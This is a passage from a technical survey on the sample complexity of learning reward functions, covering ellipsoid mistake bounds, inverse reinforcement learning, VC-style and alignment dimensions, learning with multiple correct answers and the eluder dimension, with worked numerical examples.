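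Suppose the learner makes a mistake with a policy whose features are x, and the person demonstrates one with features x*. Two inequalities follow:

(w* + u)·(x* − x) > ε, because the learner's policy was more than ε worse,

(c + u)·(x* − x) ≤ 0, because the learner's policy was the best one under c.

Subtracting the second from the first removes the task reward and leaves

(w* − c)·(x* − x) > ε.

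So w* lies on a known side of a plane through the centre of the ellipsoid. The learner discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half. The new ellipsoid has at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times the volume of the old one, by a standard result from linear programming.

The volume can't shrink forever, because the learner never discards weights close to w*. Any discarded w has (w − c)·(x* − x) < 0, and combining this with the last inequality gives (w* − w)·(x* − x) > ε. The absolute values of the entries of x* − x sum to at most 2, so w must differ from w* by more than ε/2 in some coordinate. The learner therefore keeps all possible weights within ε/2 of w* in every coordinate, and this region contains a ball of radius ε/4 even if w* is at a corner of the cube of possible weights.

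The first ellipsoid is the ball of radius √d around the cube. The volume can therefore fall by a factor of at most (4√d/ε)^d, and each mistake lowers its logarithm by at least 1/(2(d+1)). The number of mistakes M satisfies

M ≤ 2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d/ε).

At ε = 0.01, this is about 1,570 mistakes for ten features and 18.9 million for 1,000. If each feature can be as large as 1 and the tolerance stays at 0.01 in those units, the figures rise to about 2,080 and 32.7 million.

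These figures assume that the person demonstrates whole policies. If they show single trajectories instead, the bound grows to order d²/ε², up to logarithms, which is a 10,000-fold increase at ε = 0.01. The person steps in when the learner takes an action more than ε worse than optimal, and demonstrates from that state because a trajectory from a new start might never reach it. One trajectory is a noisy sample of the person's policy, so the learner averages over a batch of mistakes before each cut.

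### How much of the bound is real

When an adversary sets the tasks, the number of mistakes must grow with d. In the lower bound of Amin and colleagues, the true weights are random and every task concerns a single feature j. The learner chooses between an option worth zero and one worth w*_j + u_j. The adversary sets u_j so that the learner's remaining interval for this value is centred on zero. Any learner then guesses wrong about half the time, and each answer only halves the interval for that one feature. The adversary goes through all d features, then recentres the intervals and repeats, for about log₂(1/ε) rounds. At ε = 0.01, their full proof gives at least d/4 expected mistakes in each of five rounds, which is at least 1,250 expected mistakes for 1,000 features. These hard cases can also be written as ordinary decision processes with d + 1 states and two actions.

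Nearly all of the gap between 1,250 and 18.9 million comes from the ellipsoid. Each new ellipsoid includes some weights that the learner has already ruled out, and with 1,000 features a mistake is guaranteed to shrink the volume by only 0.05%. A learner could instead keep the exact remaining region and act on its centre of gravity. Grünbaum proved in 1960 that any plane through the centre of gravity of a convex region leaves at least 1/e of the volume, about 37%, on each side, so every mistake would remove at least that share of the region. The rest of the proof still works and shows that M is at most about 2.2·d·ln(4/ε), which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. At ε = 0.01 this bound is about 130 mistakes for ten features and 13,000 for 1,000. However, the exact centre of gravity of a region in 1,000 dimensions is very hard to compute, while an ellipsoid needs only a centre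 and a d × d matrix.

### Hand-made and learned features

A hand-written driving reward might have ten features. The ellipsoid bound is then 1,570 mistakes, which is high but not absurd. At one mistake a day, the learner would reach it in a little over four years. Learned features are far more numerous. A typical reward model for a language model applies one layer of weights to the network's last internal representation, which often has thousands of entries. With 1,000 entries and one correction a minute, the learner would take 36 years to reach the ellipsoid bound of 18.9 million mistakes, but nine days to reach a bound of 13,000. So the ellipsoid bound is too large to be useful in practice for learned features, but the class itself can still be learned.

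Both bounds assume the features are fixed before the first task. If training also adjusts the features, d understates the size of the reward class. If no linear combination of the features captures r*, neither bound applies.

The number of features matters much less if the learner only has to match the expert. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, every feature is at most 1 in size, and the learner knows the environment. It needs

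(32/ε²) · ln(2d/δ)

expert trajectories to find a policy at most ε worse than the expert's under r*. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 19,000 trajectories with ten features and 34,000 with 1,000. The learner has to estimate only the expert's average for each feature, and a union bound over d averages costs just log d. If it gets all the averages nearly right, it also gets the expert's value nearly right under every reward in the class. But it may have no idea which of those rewards is r*.

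### When the environment stays the same

Amin and colleagues also study a learner that can choose the task reward but not the environment. If some combination of features has the same average under every policy, its weight doesn't affect behaviour under any task reward, so the learner can't find that weight. Identification therefore requires the average features of the available policies to differ in every direction of feature space.

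They measure this with a number called the spread. Write the feature vectors of K policies as the columns of a matrix, subtract the average column from each, and take the d-th largest singular value. This is small if the policies barely differ in some direction. After order d²·log(d/ε) rounds, every weight can be known to within

ε · √((K − 1)/2) / spread.

For example, suppose there are two features and three policies with average features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The spread is 0.58 and the error is at most 1.7ε. If the second policy's average features are (0, 0.01) instead, the spread falls to 0.007 and the error bound rises to 141ε. At ε = 0.01 the bound is 1.41, which is vacuous because guessing zero for a weight between −1 and 1 is never off by more than 1. The number of policies can be exponential in the number of states, but the learner can apply the formula to any subset of them,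 such as a few that differ strongly.

The learner has to make mistakes to get this guarantee. It sets the task reward to the negative of its current estimate, so that all policies look equally good to it, and the guarantee holds for some tie-breaking rule that makes it err. Amin and colleagues also prove that, for arbitrary tasks, the learner's weights are within ε of the true weights once no possible task could cause another mistake. A learner that doesn't choose its tasks can't make itself reach that point.

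Restricting the reward to a few features can also remove the ambiguity from potential shaping. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour treat a reward on S states and A actions as a vector of S·A numbers, which shaping can change in S independent directions. If no nonzero combination of the features is a shaping change and the expert's randomness has a suitable known form, unlimited demonstrations in one environment identify r* exactly. With 100 states and four actions, at most 300 independent features can meet the first condition, and each safety constraint that limits the expert can lower that maximum by one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a learned reward carries over to all slightly different transition probabilities and all constraint levels only if it equals r* up to a constant.

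### Paying for the environment

The feature bounds so far assume that the learner knows the transition probabilities. If it has to estimate them, the bounds usually depend on the number of states again, even when the reward is simple.

The bounds of Zhao and colleagues depend on the complexity of the reward class and on several other factors. Learning a map that generates every reward consistent with the expert's behaviour, from expert trajectories alone, takes on the order of H³·S·log N/ε² episodes, where N is the covering number they use. With S = 100 states, H = 10 steps and ε = 0.1, log N is about 690 if the value functions are unrestricted, and the formula gives 6.9 billion episodes before constants. If the value functions lie in a ten-dimensional space, log N falls to about 69 and the total to 690 million, but the bound still grows linearly with S.

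When the learner explores for itself, the bound becomes H⁴·S·A·log N/ε² and covers every policy, not only the expert's. But Zhao and colleagues prove this only for ε below H^(−9)·(SA)^(−6). In the same environment with four actions, this threshold is about 2 × 10^(−25), which is too small for the theorem to be useful in practice.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, show that making both the rewards and the transition probabilities linear in d known features doesn't remove the dependence on the number of states S if the target is the full set of rewards under which the expert is optimal. Any method still needs at least order S observations of the expert, because a single unseen choice can change the set drastically. For instance, if no plane separates the features of the expert's actions from those of the rejected actions, the only linear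 reward left is zero everywhere. The dependence on S goes away if the learner already knows the expert's policy.

Their solution is to relax the target. The learner estimates how far the expert's behavior falls short of optimal under a given reward, and accepts the reward if this loss is small. Lazzati and colleagues give the example of an expert who values a muffin at 1, cake at 0.99 and soup at −1, and therefore eats the muffin. A reward that swaps the values of muffin and cake has a loss of 0.01, while one that puts soup at 1 and the other two at −1 has a loss of 2. Neither reward meets the old target, but the first can meet the new one.

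With this target, their bounds depend on which parts of the problem are linear. The figures below are for 10,000 states, four actions, ten features, ten steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and they omit constants and hidden logarithmic factors.

| What is linear in the features | Expert trajectories | Exploration episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | H³SA·log(1/δ)/ε² = 12 billion | H³SA·(S + log(1/δ))/ε² = 40 trillion |
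| Rewards | H³d·log(1/δ)/ε² = 3 million | H³SA·(S + log(1/δ))/ε² = 40 trillion |
| Rewards and transitions | H³d·log(1/δ)/ε² = 3 million | H⁵d·(d + log(1/δ))/ε² = 1.3 billion |

Linear rewards reduce the data needed from the expert by a factor of four thousand, but they don't reduce the exploration needed, which becomes independent of S only when the transitions are linear too. Lazzati and colleagues show a matching lower bound for classifying all possible rewards when nothing is linear, so the 40 trillion is not just the result of a loose proof. The extra factor S in that bound comes from the size of the reward class, since it disappears if the learner has only one reward to classify.

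The softer target gives up some information about r*. A reward that values the muffin at 0.99, cake at −1 and soup at 1 also has a loss of only 0.01, although this expert hates soup and likes cake, which we can't learn by watching them eat muffins.

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the learner knows the expert's policy and wants any reward that makes it optimal, so it needs samples only to estimate the environment's transitions. They also assume that, under some reward whose absolute values sum to 1, the expert's action is better than every other action by at least β in every state. Their upper bound on the samples needed grows like n²·log(nk)/β² for n states and k actions. With 100 states, four actions, β = 0.1, a discount factor of 0.9, a 1% chance of reaching each state in one step and a failure probability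 of δ = 0.05, their explicit formula gives 540 trillion samples. The lower bound in Komanduru and Honorio (2021), *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is only of order n·log n, about 460 before constants, so the number of samples actually needed could be far smaller.

### Experiments with chosen environments

Two groups have tested whether choosing environments helps when the learner has only limited control over them. Amin and Singh used a maze on a 10 × 10 grid in which the learner could add or remove walls. One random square had reward 10, five had reward 1 and the rest had 0. In each round the learner picked a maze and saw the agent's full optimal policy. The greedy version aimed to pick the maze that would rule out the largest volume of candidate rewards in the worst case. It approximated this choice by comparing ten sampled mazes on 1,000 sampled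 rewards.

They measured the largest error on any square, averaged over 20 simulations. With a single maze, the error stayed above 5, even with the best of 100 random mazes and the best setting of the inference method. After 25 rounds, the better of two random ways of choosing mazes had an error of 0.97, and the greedy learner had an error of 0.27. An error of 0.97 is about the difference between a square worth 1 and a square worth 0, so only the greedy learner could reliably find the minor rewards. The tournament-and-gamble method would guarantee similar accuracy in about 19 experiments, but it needs transitions that no arrangement of walls can produce.

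Amin and Singh's theorem for the greedy rule is much weaker than this result. It guarantees that the greedy rule eliminates nearly as much volume as the best possible strategy when given more experiments by a logarithmic factor. That factor can be large because volume shrinks exponentially with the number of states. For example, narrowing each of 100 rewards to a tenth of its range leaves 10^(−100) of the original volume, and the natural logarithm of 10^100 is about 230. The guarantee therefore requires about 230 times as many experiments for the greedy rule as for the best strategy.

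In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024) describe a learner that chooses the environments in which the expert gives demonstrations. For each environment, the learner finds the policy with the smallest expected loss under its current beliefs about the reward, and it picks the environment where this loss is largest. It therefore doesn't request demonstrations to resolve uncertainty about states that no good policy would visit. In an experiment with three goal squares and several strips of lava, the learner saw two trajectories in each of three mazes and located all three goals and most of the lava. From one fixed maze it found only the nearest goal, because the expert never went to the others. It also didn't find every goal from random mazes, some of which had no route to any goal.

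Kleine Buening and colleagues ran a larger test on a continuous maze and three simulated robots, with neural-network rewards in place of fixed features. Each method received 50 expert trajectories. For the learner that chose its environments and the one that drew them at random, these trajectories came from five environments, or ten in the maze, out of a set of 20. They then trained new policies on the learned rewards in ten unseen environments with different walls, gravity or body shapes. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 100, with standard errors after the ± sign.

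| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 |
| Hopper | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 |
| Swimmer | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 |

Averaged over the four tasks, using several random environments instead of one adds 14 points, and choosing the environments adds another 6. Variety seems to account for most of the gain, and the benefit of choosing is uncertain because each task had only five to ten runs. On Swimmer, copying the expert's actions scored 130, so a learned reward didn't help there. In the continuous maze, extra trajectories from the single environment brought no significant improvement, while the learner that kept choosing new environments improved until about 25 trajectories and then levelled off at around 65.

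## VC-style dimensions of reward classes

The number of features measures the complexity of a reward class only if every reward is a weighted sum of the same known features. VC-style dimensions apply to any class because they are based on how many different sets of judgements the rewards can produce on a few examples, not on the formula for the rewards.

### Shattering

Suppose each reward assigns every response either 1 (acceptable) or 0 (unacceptable). A reward class shatters a set of responses if, for every way of labelling them, some reward in the class gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if it shatters arbitrarily large sets.

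The class of rewards that accept a response when its length lies between some minimum and some maximum has VC dimension 2, although there are infinitely many such ranges. The class shatters two responses of 100 and 200 words, because a range of lengths can include both, either one or neither. It doesn't shatter any three responses, because a range that includes the shortest and the longest also includes the one in between.

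On 1,000 responses of different lengths, these rewards produce only 500,501 of the 2^1,000 possible patterns of labels. On those responses, the infinite class therefore acts like a finite class of at most 500,501 rewards, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 13. In general, a class of VC dimension d produces at most (n + 1)^d patterns on n responses. The logarithm of that number grows only like d·log n, so a version of the union bound still works.

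Ben-David (2015), in *Notes on Classes with Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension 1*, states the theorem that a class of yes/no functions is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite, in which case the learner can pick any function that best fits the examples. He also constructs pathological classes of dimension 1 on which this rule fails, for measure-theoretic reasons that don't matter in practice.

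If a reward accepts a response when a weighted sum of d features is positive, the VC dimension is d, the number of weights. In other classes, the VC dimension can exceed the number of parameters. For example, suppose a single number t between 0 and 1 defines the reward, which accepts the answer to prompt i if the i-th binary digit of t is 1. Every pattern of labels on any number of prompts corresponds to some t, so this class has one parameter and infinite VC dimension.

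For a class of real-valued reward functions, the pseudo-dimension is the largest number of responses that can each be assigned a cut-off so that every pattern of rewards above and below the cut-offs is produced by some function in the class. The fat-shattering dimension also requires the rewards to clear each cut-off by a fixed margin. According to *Is Efficient PAC Learning Possible with an Oracle* (2024), this dimension determines which real-valued classes are learnable without assuming realizability.

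### Economic models of preference

Economists have computed VC dimensions for several models of what people want. In *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, Basu and Echenique (2020) consider a person who chooses between two options whose payoffs depend on which of n possible states of the world occurs. Each pair of options is a point, and the person's choice is its label. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of pairs for which the model can explain every possible combination of choices, so no choices from that set could refute it.

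In expected utility theory, a person assigns a probability to each of n states and picks the option with the higher expected payoff. This reward is linear in the payoffs, with the probabilities as weights, and the class of such rewards has a VC dimension of about n.

Choquet expected utility also covers people who prefer bets with well-understood odds. It gives every set of states its own weight, and the weights need not add up like probabilities. With ten states, for example, we can offer 252 bets that each pay $1 if one of five particular states occurs, each against a sure 50 cents. None of these sets of five contains another, so any combination of accepted and refused bets fits the model. The VC dimension is therefore at least 252.

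In the max–min model, the person considers a set of probability distributions and judges each option by its lowest average payoff across them. With three or more states, the VC dimension is infinite. The distributions over three states form a triangle, and any number of points can lie on a circle inside it. For each point, there is a question whose answer depends on whether the person's set extends to that point. A polygon whose corners are any subset of these points excludes the rest, so every pattern of answers is possible. With two states, the person's set is an interval with two endpoints, and the VC dimension is 2.

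The last column of the table uses the generic formula (dimension + ln(1/δ))/ε with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01.

| Model | VC dimension, 10 states | VC dimension, 20 states | Comparisons needed, 20 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | about 10 | about 20 | about 490 |
| Choquet expected utility | 252 to 1,025 | 184,756 to 1,048,577 | 3.7 to 21 million |
| Max–min expected utility | infinite | infinite | no finite number |

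These figures hold for a person who values money linearly, and would be higher under other attitudes to risk. Restricting the max–min model to sets with a limited number of corners would make its dimension finite. *Learning Time Dependent Choice* (2018) shows that models of how people discount payoffs over T periods have a dimension between T − 1 and T + 1, which makes them about as simple as expected utility.

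Basu and Echenique give single-peaked preferences as an example of a class with finite VC dimension, but a small change in the assumptions can make the dimension infinite. Someone with an ideal room temperature has single-peaked preferences if they like a room less the further it is from the ideal in either direction. If only the distance matters, their choice between two temperatures shows on which side of the midpoint the ideal lies, and the dimension is 1. But the definition also allows people to mind cold and heat to different degrees, and then the dimension is infinite. For example, suppose we ask someone whose ideal is 20 degrees to choose between 10 and 30 degrees, between 15 and 25, and between 18 and 22. They can prefer either temperature in each pair and still like both temperatures in an inner pair more than both in an outer pair. Every pattern of answers is therefore possible,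 however many nested pairs we add.

*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) shows that, under some conditions on the preferences and the questions, the preference that best fits a person's choices converges to the true one even if the VC dimension is infinite. A finite dimension adds a sample size, fixed in advance, that is enough for every preference in the class. Without one, the learner can't tell how much more data it needs. The same distinction applies to real-valued utilities. *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (2012) reports an earlier proof that the class of all utility functions that increase with consumption has infinite fat-shattering dimension, so no finite sample gives a guarantee for every distribution of observations. Limiting how sharply utility can jump makes the dimension finite.

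### Infinite VC dimension without any need for data

The VC dimension measures how hard it is to predict every label, but an assistant only has to give one good response. Hanneke and colleagues show how large this difference can be in a setting where a fixed model, the reference policy, proposes k responses to each prompt and the learner picks one. On every prompt, each response the policy proposes is good with probability at least γ. In the training data, all k responses to each prompt are labeled good or bad.

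Suppose every prompt has two possible responses, A and B. Every reward in the class accepts A on all prompts, and the class includes a reward for every possible pattern of accepting and rejecting B across prompts. The VC dimension is infinite, because the B responses to any number of prompts can have any pattern of labels. The learner still needs no training data, because it can output A if the reference policy has proposed it and B otherwise. A is always good. If all k proposals are B, B is also good unless the reference policy has failed to propose any good response. With γ = 1/2, the chance of that failure is below 2% after six proposals.

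The standard method of fitting a reward to the labels can fail here. If r* rejects B on every prompt, a reward that fits the training data perfectly may still accept B on every unseen prompt. A and B then get equal reward on those prompts, and a learner that breaks the tie in favour of B is wrong on nearly all of them. The failure depends entirely on how the learner breaks ties, and accuracy on the training data doesn't improve that choice.

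Treating the problem as predicting exactly which of the k responses are good doesn't help either, because Hanneke and colleagues show that the usual dimension for problems with more than two labels is also infinite for this class.

### The alignment dimension

The alignment dimension counts only disagreements that affect which response to give. Take d pairs of responses, where both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. The class shatters these pairs if, for every way of choosing one response from each pair, some reward accepts all the chosen responses and rejects the other response in each pair. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which the class shatters some set of d pairs. It is 0 in the example with A and B, because no reward rejects A.

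Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class of binary rewards is learnable in their setting if and only if its alignment dimension is finite. Learnable here means that for any γ, ε and δ, some finite number of proposals per prompt and some finite number of training examples are enough.

Shattering d pairs takes at least 2^d different rewards, one for each way of choosing a response from every pair, so the alignment dimension of a finite class is at most log₂ |R|. A class that shatters d pairs also shatters the d first responses in those pairs, so the alignment dimension is at most the VC dimension.

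For 1,024 candidates, the alignment dimension is therefore at most 10. Chakraborty and Ma's lower-bound class with ten rare prompts reaches this limit, since its candidates include every way of choosing one answer to each prompt. But in the class where each of 1,024 rewards accepts one response, the dimension is 1, because no reward accepts a response from each of two pairs. A learner that had to find the acceptable response by itself needed up to 1,023 yes/no questions for that class. Here, the reference policy generates that response with probability at least γ, so a few labelled examples are likely to include it.

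### The pairwise tournament

To prove that a finite dimension is enough, Hanneke and colleagues train a comparator, which takes two responses to the same prompt and guesses which is better:

1. From each training example, the learner picks two of the k responses at random.
2. It discards the pair if both responses are good or both are bad.
3. It trains the comparator on the remaining pairs.
4. For a new prompt, it compares every pair of proposed responses and gives the winner of each comparison one point.
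5. It returns a response with the most points.

Suppose the comparator is right on every pair that contains one good and one bad response. If there are two good responses and four bad ones, each good response beats all four bad ones and scores at least 4. A bad response can beat only the three other bad ones, so it scores at most 3. The same argument works for any number of good and bad responses, as long as there is at least one good response. It doesn't matter how the comparator ranks two good or two bad responses.

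Because those rankings don't matter, the comparator has to learn a function that is undefined on some pairs. Such functions are called partial concepts, and *Is Efficient PAC Learning Possible with an Oracle* notes that the VC dimension determines their learnability too. For the comparator, this VC dimension equals the alignment dimension of the reward class.

The learner can fail in two ways. The proposals may include no good response, which happens with probability at most ε/2 if k is at least (1/γ)·ln(2/ε). Or the comparator may be wrong on one of the k(k − 1)/2 pairs. To keep that probability below ε/2 as well, its error on a single random pair must be below ε/(k(k − 1)). The number of training examples is therefore of order

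(k²/ε) · (d + log(1/δ)),

where d is the alignment dimension. With d = 10, γ = 1/2, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the learner needs eight proposals per prompt, and the formula gives about 19,000 examples before constants. It also hides logarithms, which matter here. The full bound multiplies d by the square of ln(dk/ε), which is 54 in this case, and the total rises to about 700,000.

The factor k² may be an artefact of the method, which uses only one pair from each training example. The corresponding lower bound is weak. It shows that every learner can fail if d is greater than 4mk², where m is the number of training examples. With eight proposals, it applies only if d is above 256, even for a single training example. The proof takes d shattered pairs, decides by coin flips which response in each pair is good, and has the reference policy draw responses at random from all the pairs. The training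 data then cover at most mk pairs, and if d is large enough, all the responses to a new prompt probably come from other pairs, where the learner can only guess. This rules out learning when the dimension is infinite, but Hanneke and colleagues leave the best sample size for a finite dimension as an open problem.

### Why simpler methods fail

A more familiar approach is to learn a reward function from the data and then give the response that scores highest. Hanneke and colleagues construct a reward class on which this approach fails whenever the learned reward is binary. Each prompt has 11 responses in a fixed order. Under the true reward, all responses up to some cut-off are good and the rest are bad, and the cut-off varies unpredictably between prompts. The reference policy produces only the last good response and the first bad one, equally often.

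On a new prompt, the learned reward helps only if it accepts one of these two responses and rejects the other. If the true cut-off is equally likely to be in any of ten places, a guessed cut-off is right one time in ten. Otherwise both responses get the same score, and a random choice between them is wrong half the time. The error is therefore 45%, and no other binary reward fixed in advance does better. Yet the alignment dimension is 0 because a later response is never good when an earlier one is bad, so the learner can always give the earliest response on offer.

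This is not a strong argument against the reward models in common use, which give real-valued scores, because a score that falls from the first response to the last would solve this problem. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether learning a real-valued reward and then maximising it works for every class of finite alignment dimension.

Pessimism is another natural strategy. The learner keeps every candidate reward that fits the training data and accepts at least one of the new prompt's proposals, then gives a response that all these candidates accept. On the class with cut-offs, the learner picks the earliest response.

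The pessimistic learner fails on a variation of the example with A and B. A is still good on every prompt except one, where B is certain to be good but A may not be, and the learner isn't told which prompt that is. When both responses are available for a new prompt, only A is good under some of the remaining candidate rewards, while under others this prompt is the exception and only B is good. No response is good under all of them, so the pessimistic learner cannot choose one. The alignment dimension is 1, since shattering two pairs would require a reward with two exceptions. A learner can instead give A by default and make an exception only when the training data show that A is bad. If the exceptional prompt is common, the data will probably reveal it, and if it is rare, it causes few errors.

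### Limits of the alignment dimension

Binary rewards fit tasks with an automatic checker, such as a program that runs tests on code, but not preferences between two acceptable essays. Hanneke and colleagues describe real-valued rewards and pairwise preferences as a harder, unsolved problem. They also assume realizability and training data with many labelled responses per prompt, whereas people who compare responses usually see only two. They conjecture that the alignment dimension also determines which classes are learnable when each training prompt has a single response.

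The bound depends heavily on the assumption about the reference policy. If the policy gives a good response to a hard prompt only once in 1,000 attempts, the learner needs about 3,700 proposals per prompt. For d = 10 and the same ε and δ as before, the formula then gives 4 billion training examples. The theorem also doesn't apply to a learner that has to write the response itself, because it assumes the learner only selects from the reference policy's proposals.

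### Writing an answer instead of selecting one

*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that produce their own answers, assuming that each prompt has at most ℓ correct ones. If the training data show every correct answer and the list of possible answers is finite, a dimension much like the alignment dimension determines which classes are learnable. Like the alignment dimension, it ignores any disagreement that a single answer would resolve. It counts only prompts where the rewards accept sets with no answer in common, and where the class allows every combination of such sets across prompts.

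Some of these classes are no longer learnable if the data contain only one correct answer per prompt, chosen by a demonstrator. Suppose one reward accepts exactly answers 2 and 3 on every prompt, while every other reward accepts answer 1 and either 2 or 3, depending on the prompt. A single example that lists all the correct answers shows whether 1 is correct, and after that the learner can always answer correctly.

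But if the demonstrator never gives answer 1, the learner can't tell whether the true reward is the remaining one or one of the others. If it is the remaining one, answering 1 is always wrong. If it is one of the others, answering 2 or 3 is wrong half the time on new prompts, because the correct choice between them varies unpredictably. No matter how the learner mixes these answers, its error on new prompts is at least one third in one of the two cases, and more demonstrations don't help.

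A demonstrator may show only answers that several rewards accept. The learner then can't distinguish these rewards, so it has to find answers that satisfy all of them. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues therefore form a new class from the answers that up to ℓ + 1 rewards have in common. They prove that the original class is learnable from demonstrations exactly when this new class is learnable from complete sets of correct answers.

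Their upper bound on the number of demonstrations grows like d/ε^ℓ, where d is the dimension of the new class and ℓ is the maximum number of correct answers. With ε = 0.05 and ℓ = 3, this gives 8,000 per unit of d, compared with 20 at the usual 1/ε rate. The exponent can't be improved in general. However, the constants in the lower bound are so small that for ℓ = 2 it exceeds d/ε only when ε is below about 1/37,000, so it doesn't show that ordinary accuracies require more demonstrations than the usual rate.

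Many open-ended tasks have no fixed limit on the number of correct answers. For these tasks, Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues prove that no dimension of the usual kind, meaning one whose value depends only on the finite subsets of a class, can determine which classes are learnable. The alignment dimension is of this kind, yet it works without any limit on the number of correct answers. The two results are consistent because the reference policy helps a learner that selects from proposals find a good one.

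### Littlestone dimensions and mistake bounds

When an adversary chooses the tasks, the number of mistakes is limited by the Littlestone dimension, not the VC dimension. For yes/no labels, the Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on every deterministic learner while some function in the class still fits all the labels. The quality-score thresholds of the first section have VC dimension 1 but infinite Littlestone dimension, so the number of mistakes on them has no limit.

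*Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026) extends this idea to prompts with several correct answers. It represents the adversary's strategy as a tree in which each node holds a prompt, each branch is an answer the learner might give, and the adversary's feedback determines the next prompt. The dimension is the largest number of mistakes that such a tree can guarantee on every path while at least one reward remains consistent with all the feedback on that path.

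They define one such dimension for each of three levels of feedback. After answering, the learner sees either one correct answer, one correct answer and whether its own was right, or all the correct answers. Each dimension equals the number of mistakes the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case, and is at most log₂ |R|. It is 0 exactly when every prompt has an answer that all the rewards accept, as in the first example with A and B. It is 1 in the variation with one exceptional prompt, where a learner that answers A on new prompts and repeats the demonstrated answer on old ones errs at most once.

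For the weakest feedback, Joshi and colleagues proved the log₂ |R| limit for finite classes and left infinite classes open. Pour and colleagues showed that if the dimension L is finite, on the order of (L + log(1/(εδ)))/ε random demonstrations are enough, even for an infinite class. The classes that require 1/ε^ℓ demonstrations must therefore have infinite L.

### Three candidates and no realizability

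These results assume realizability. Without it, a class of just three rewards can make learning from demonstrations impossible. Pour and colleagues give an example with one prompt and three possible answers, where each reward rejects a different answer. If one of the three is the true reward, the learner makes at most one mistake. After a single demonstration, only the two rewards that accept the demonstrated answer remain, so the learner can safely repeat that answer.

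Now let the set of correct answers change from round to round. Pour and colleagues compare the learner's mistakes with the number of rounds in which the best fixed reward doesn't match the set of correct answers exactly. The difference is the regret. The adversary demonstrates a random answer in each round, so the demonstrations carry no information. Suppose the learner gives answer 1 most often, which means at least a third of the time. The adversary can then arrange the correct answers as follows:

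- When the demonstration is 1, only 1 is correct.
- When the demonstration is 2 or 3, both 2 and 3 are correct.

The demonstrations are always correct, but the learner is wrong two thirds of the time when it answers 1 and one third of the time when it answers anything else. Over T rounds, it makes at least T/3 + T/9 mistakes on average. The reward that accepts 2 and 3 fails to match in only T/3 rounds, so the regret is at least T/9, which grows linearly with T.

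Better feedback greatly reduces the regret. Over a million rounds, the regret is at least 111,000 if the learner sees only demonstrations. If it also learns whether its own answers were right, the bound of Pour and colleagues limits the regret to about 26,000, and this limit grows only slightly faster than √T, where T is the number of rounds. If it sees all the correct answers, the expected regret is at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 mistakes, for any number of rounds.

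Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues adapt the example to random data and find the same gap. For some distributions, the expected error stays at least 1/9 above the benchmark at every sample size. They also show that the dimensions that determine learnability in the realizable case don't determine whether this failure occurs. If the three rewards instead each accept a single, different answer, those dimensions have the same values, but the class is learnable from demonstrations without realizability.

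## Eluder dimension and the cost of choosing queries in sequence

Bounds based on the VC dimension assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples. A learner that picks its own inputs breaks this assumption, because its choices depend on what it has already seen.

For example, suppose a reward is a weighted sum of a response's accuracy and its humour, and no response so far has been funny. Any candidate with the right weight on accuracy fits these data perfectly, whatever its weight on humour, and would make no errors on further responses of the same kind. But if the learner now picks the response that one of these candidates rates highest, that response may be very funny, and the candidate's reward prediction for it can be badly wrong.

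Many learners make such choices deliberately. In each round, an optimistic learner gives the response with the highest reward under any surviving candidate. If the true reward is as high as predicted, the learner has lost nothing, because r* is one of the candidates and doesn't assign any response a higher reward. If the true reward is lower, the learner has found an input where a surviving candidate is wrong. Its total loss therefore depends on how often a candidate that fits all the earlier data can still be wrong at the next input, which the eluder dimension limits.

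### The definition and linear rewards

Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, fix a reference reward f* and a tolerance ε. They look for the largest m for which there are inputs x₁, …, x_m and candidates f₁, …, f_m such that, for every i,

|f_i(x_i) − f*(x_i)| > ε and Σ_{j<i} (f_i(x_j) − f*(x_j))² ≤ ε².

Each candidate f_i nearly agrees with f* on all the earlier inputs but differs from it by more than ε at input i. The eluder dimension is the length m of the longest such sequence, over every choice of f* in the class and every tolerance of at least ε. Russo and Van Roy introduced the idea in 2013. Their definition compares pairs of candidates instead of comparing each candidate with a fixed f*, and it never gives a smaller dimension than the one here.

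For linear rewards with d features, the eluder dimension is of order d·log(1/ε) when the feature and weight vectors have length at most 1. The source of the logarithm can be seen with a single feature. Suppose ε = 0.01 and f* is zero everywhere. At an input with feature value 1/64, a weight of 0.65 gives a reward of 0.0102, just over the tolerance. At the next input, with feature value 1/32, a weight of 0.325 gives 0.0102 again, but only 0.0051 at the earlier input. Doubling the feature value until it reaches 1 gives seven inputs, and repeating the sequence for each feature gives 7d.

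The upper bound uses a matrix that records which directions of feature space the inputs have covered. If a candidate nearly agrees with f* on all earlier inputs but not on the new one, the new input must point in a direction that the earlier ones barely covered. Adding it to the record multiplies the determinant of the matrix by at least 3/2. The determinant can't grow that fast for long, because no input is longer than 1, and Li and colleagues' proof leads to the inequality

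(3/2)^(m/d) ≤ 1 + (m/d) · 4/ε².

At ε = 0.01, this allows about 35 inputs per feature. The eluder dimension is therefore between 70 and about 350 for ten features, and between 7,000 and about 35,000 for 1,000. The logarithm of the covering number also grows like d·log(1/ε), so for linear rewards the two measures differ by at most a constant factor.

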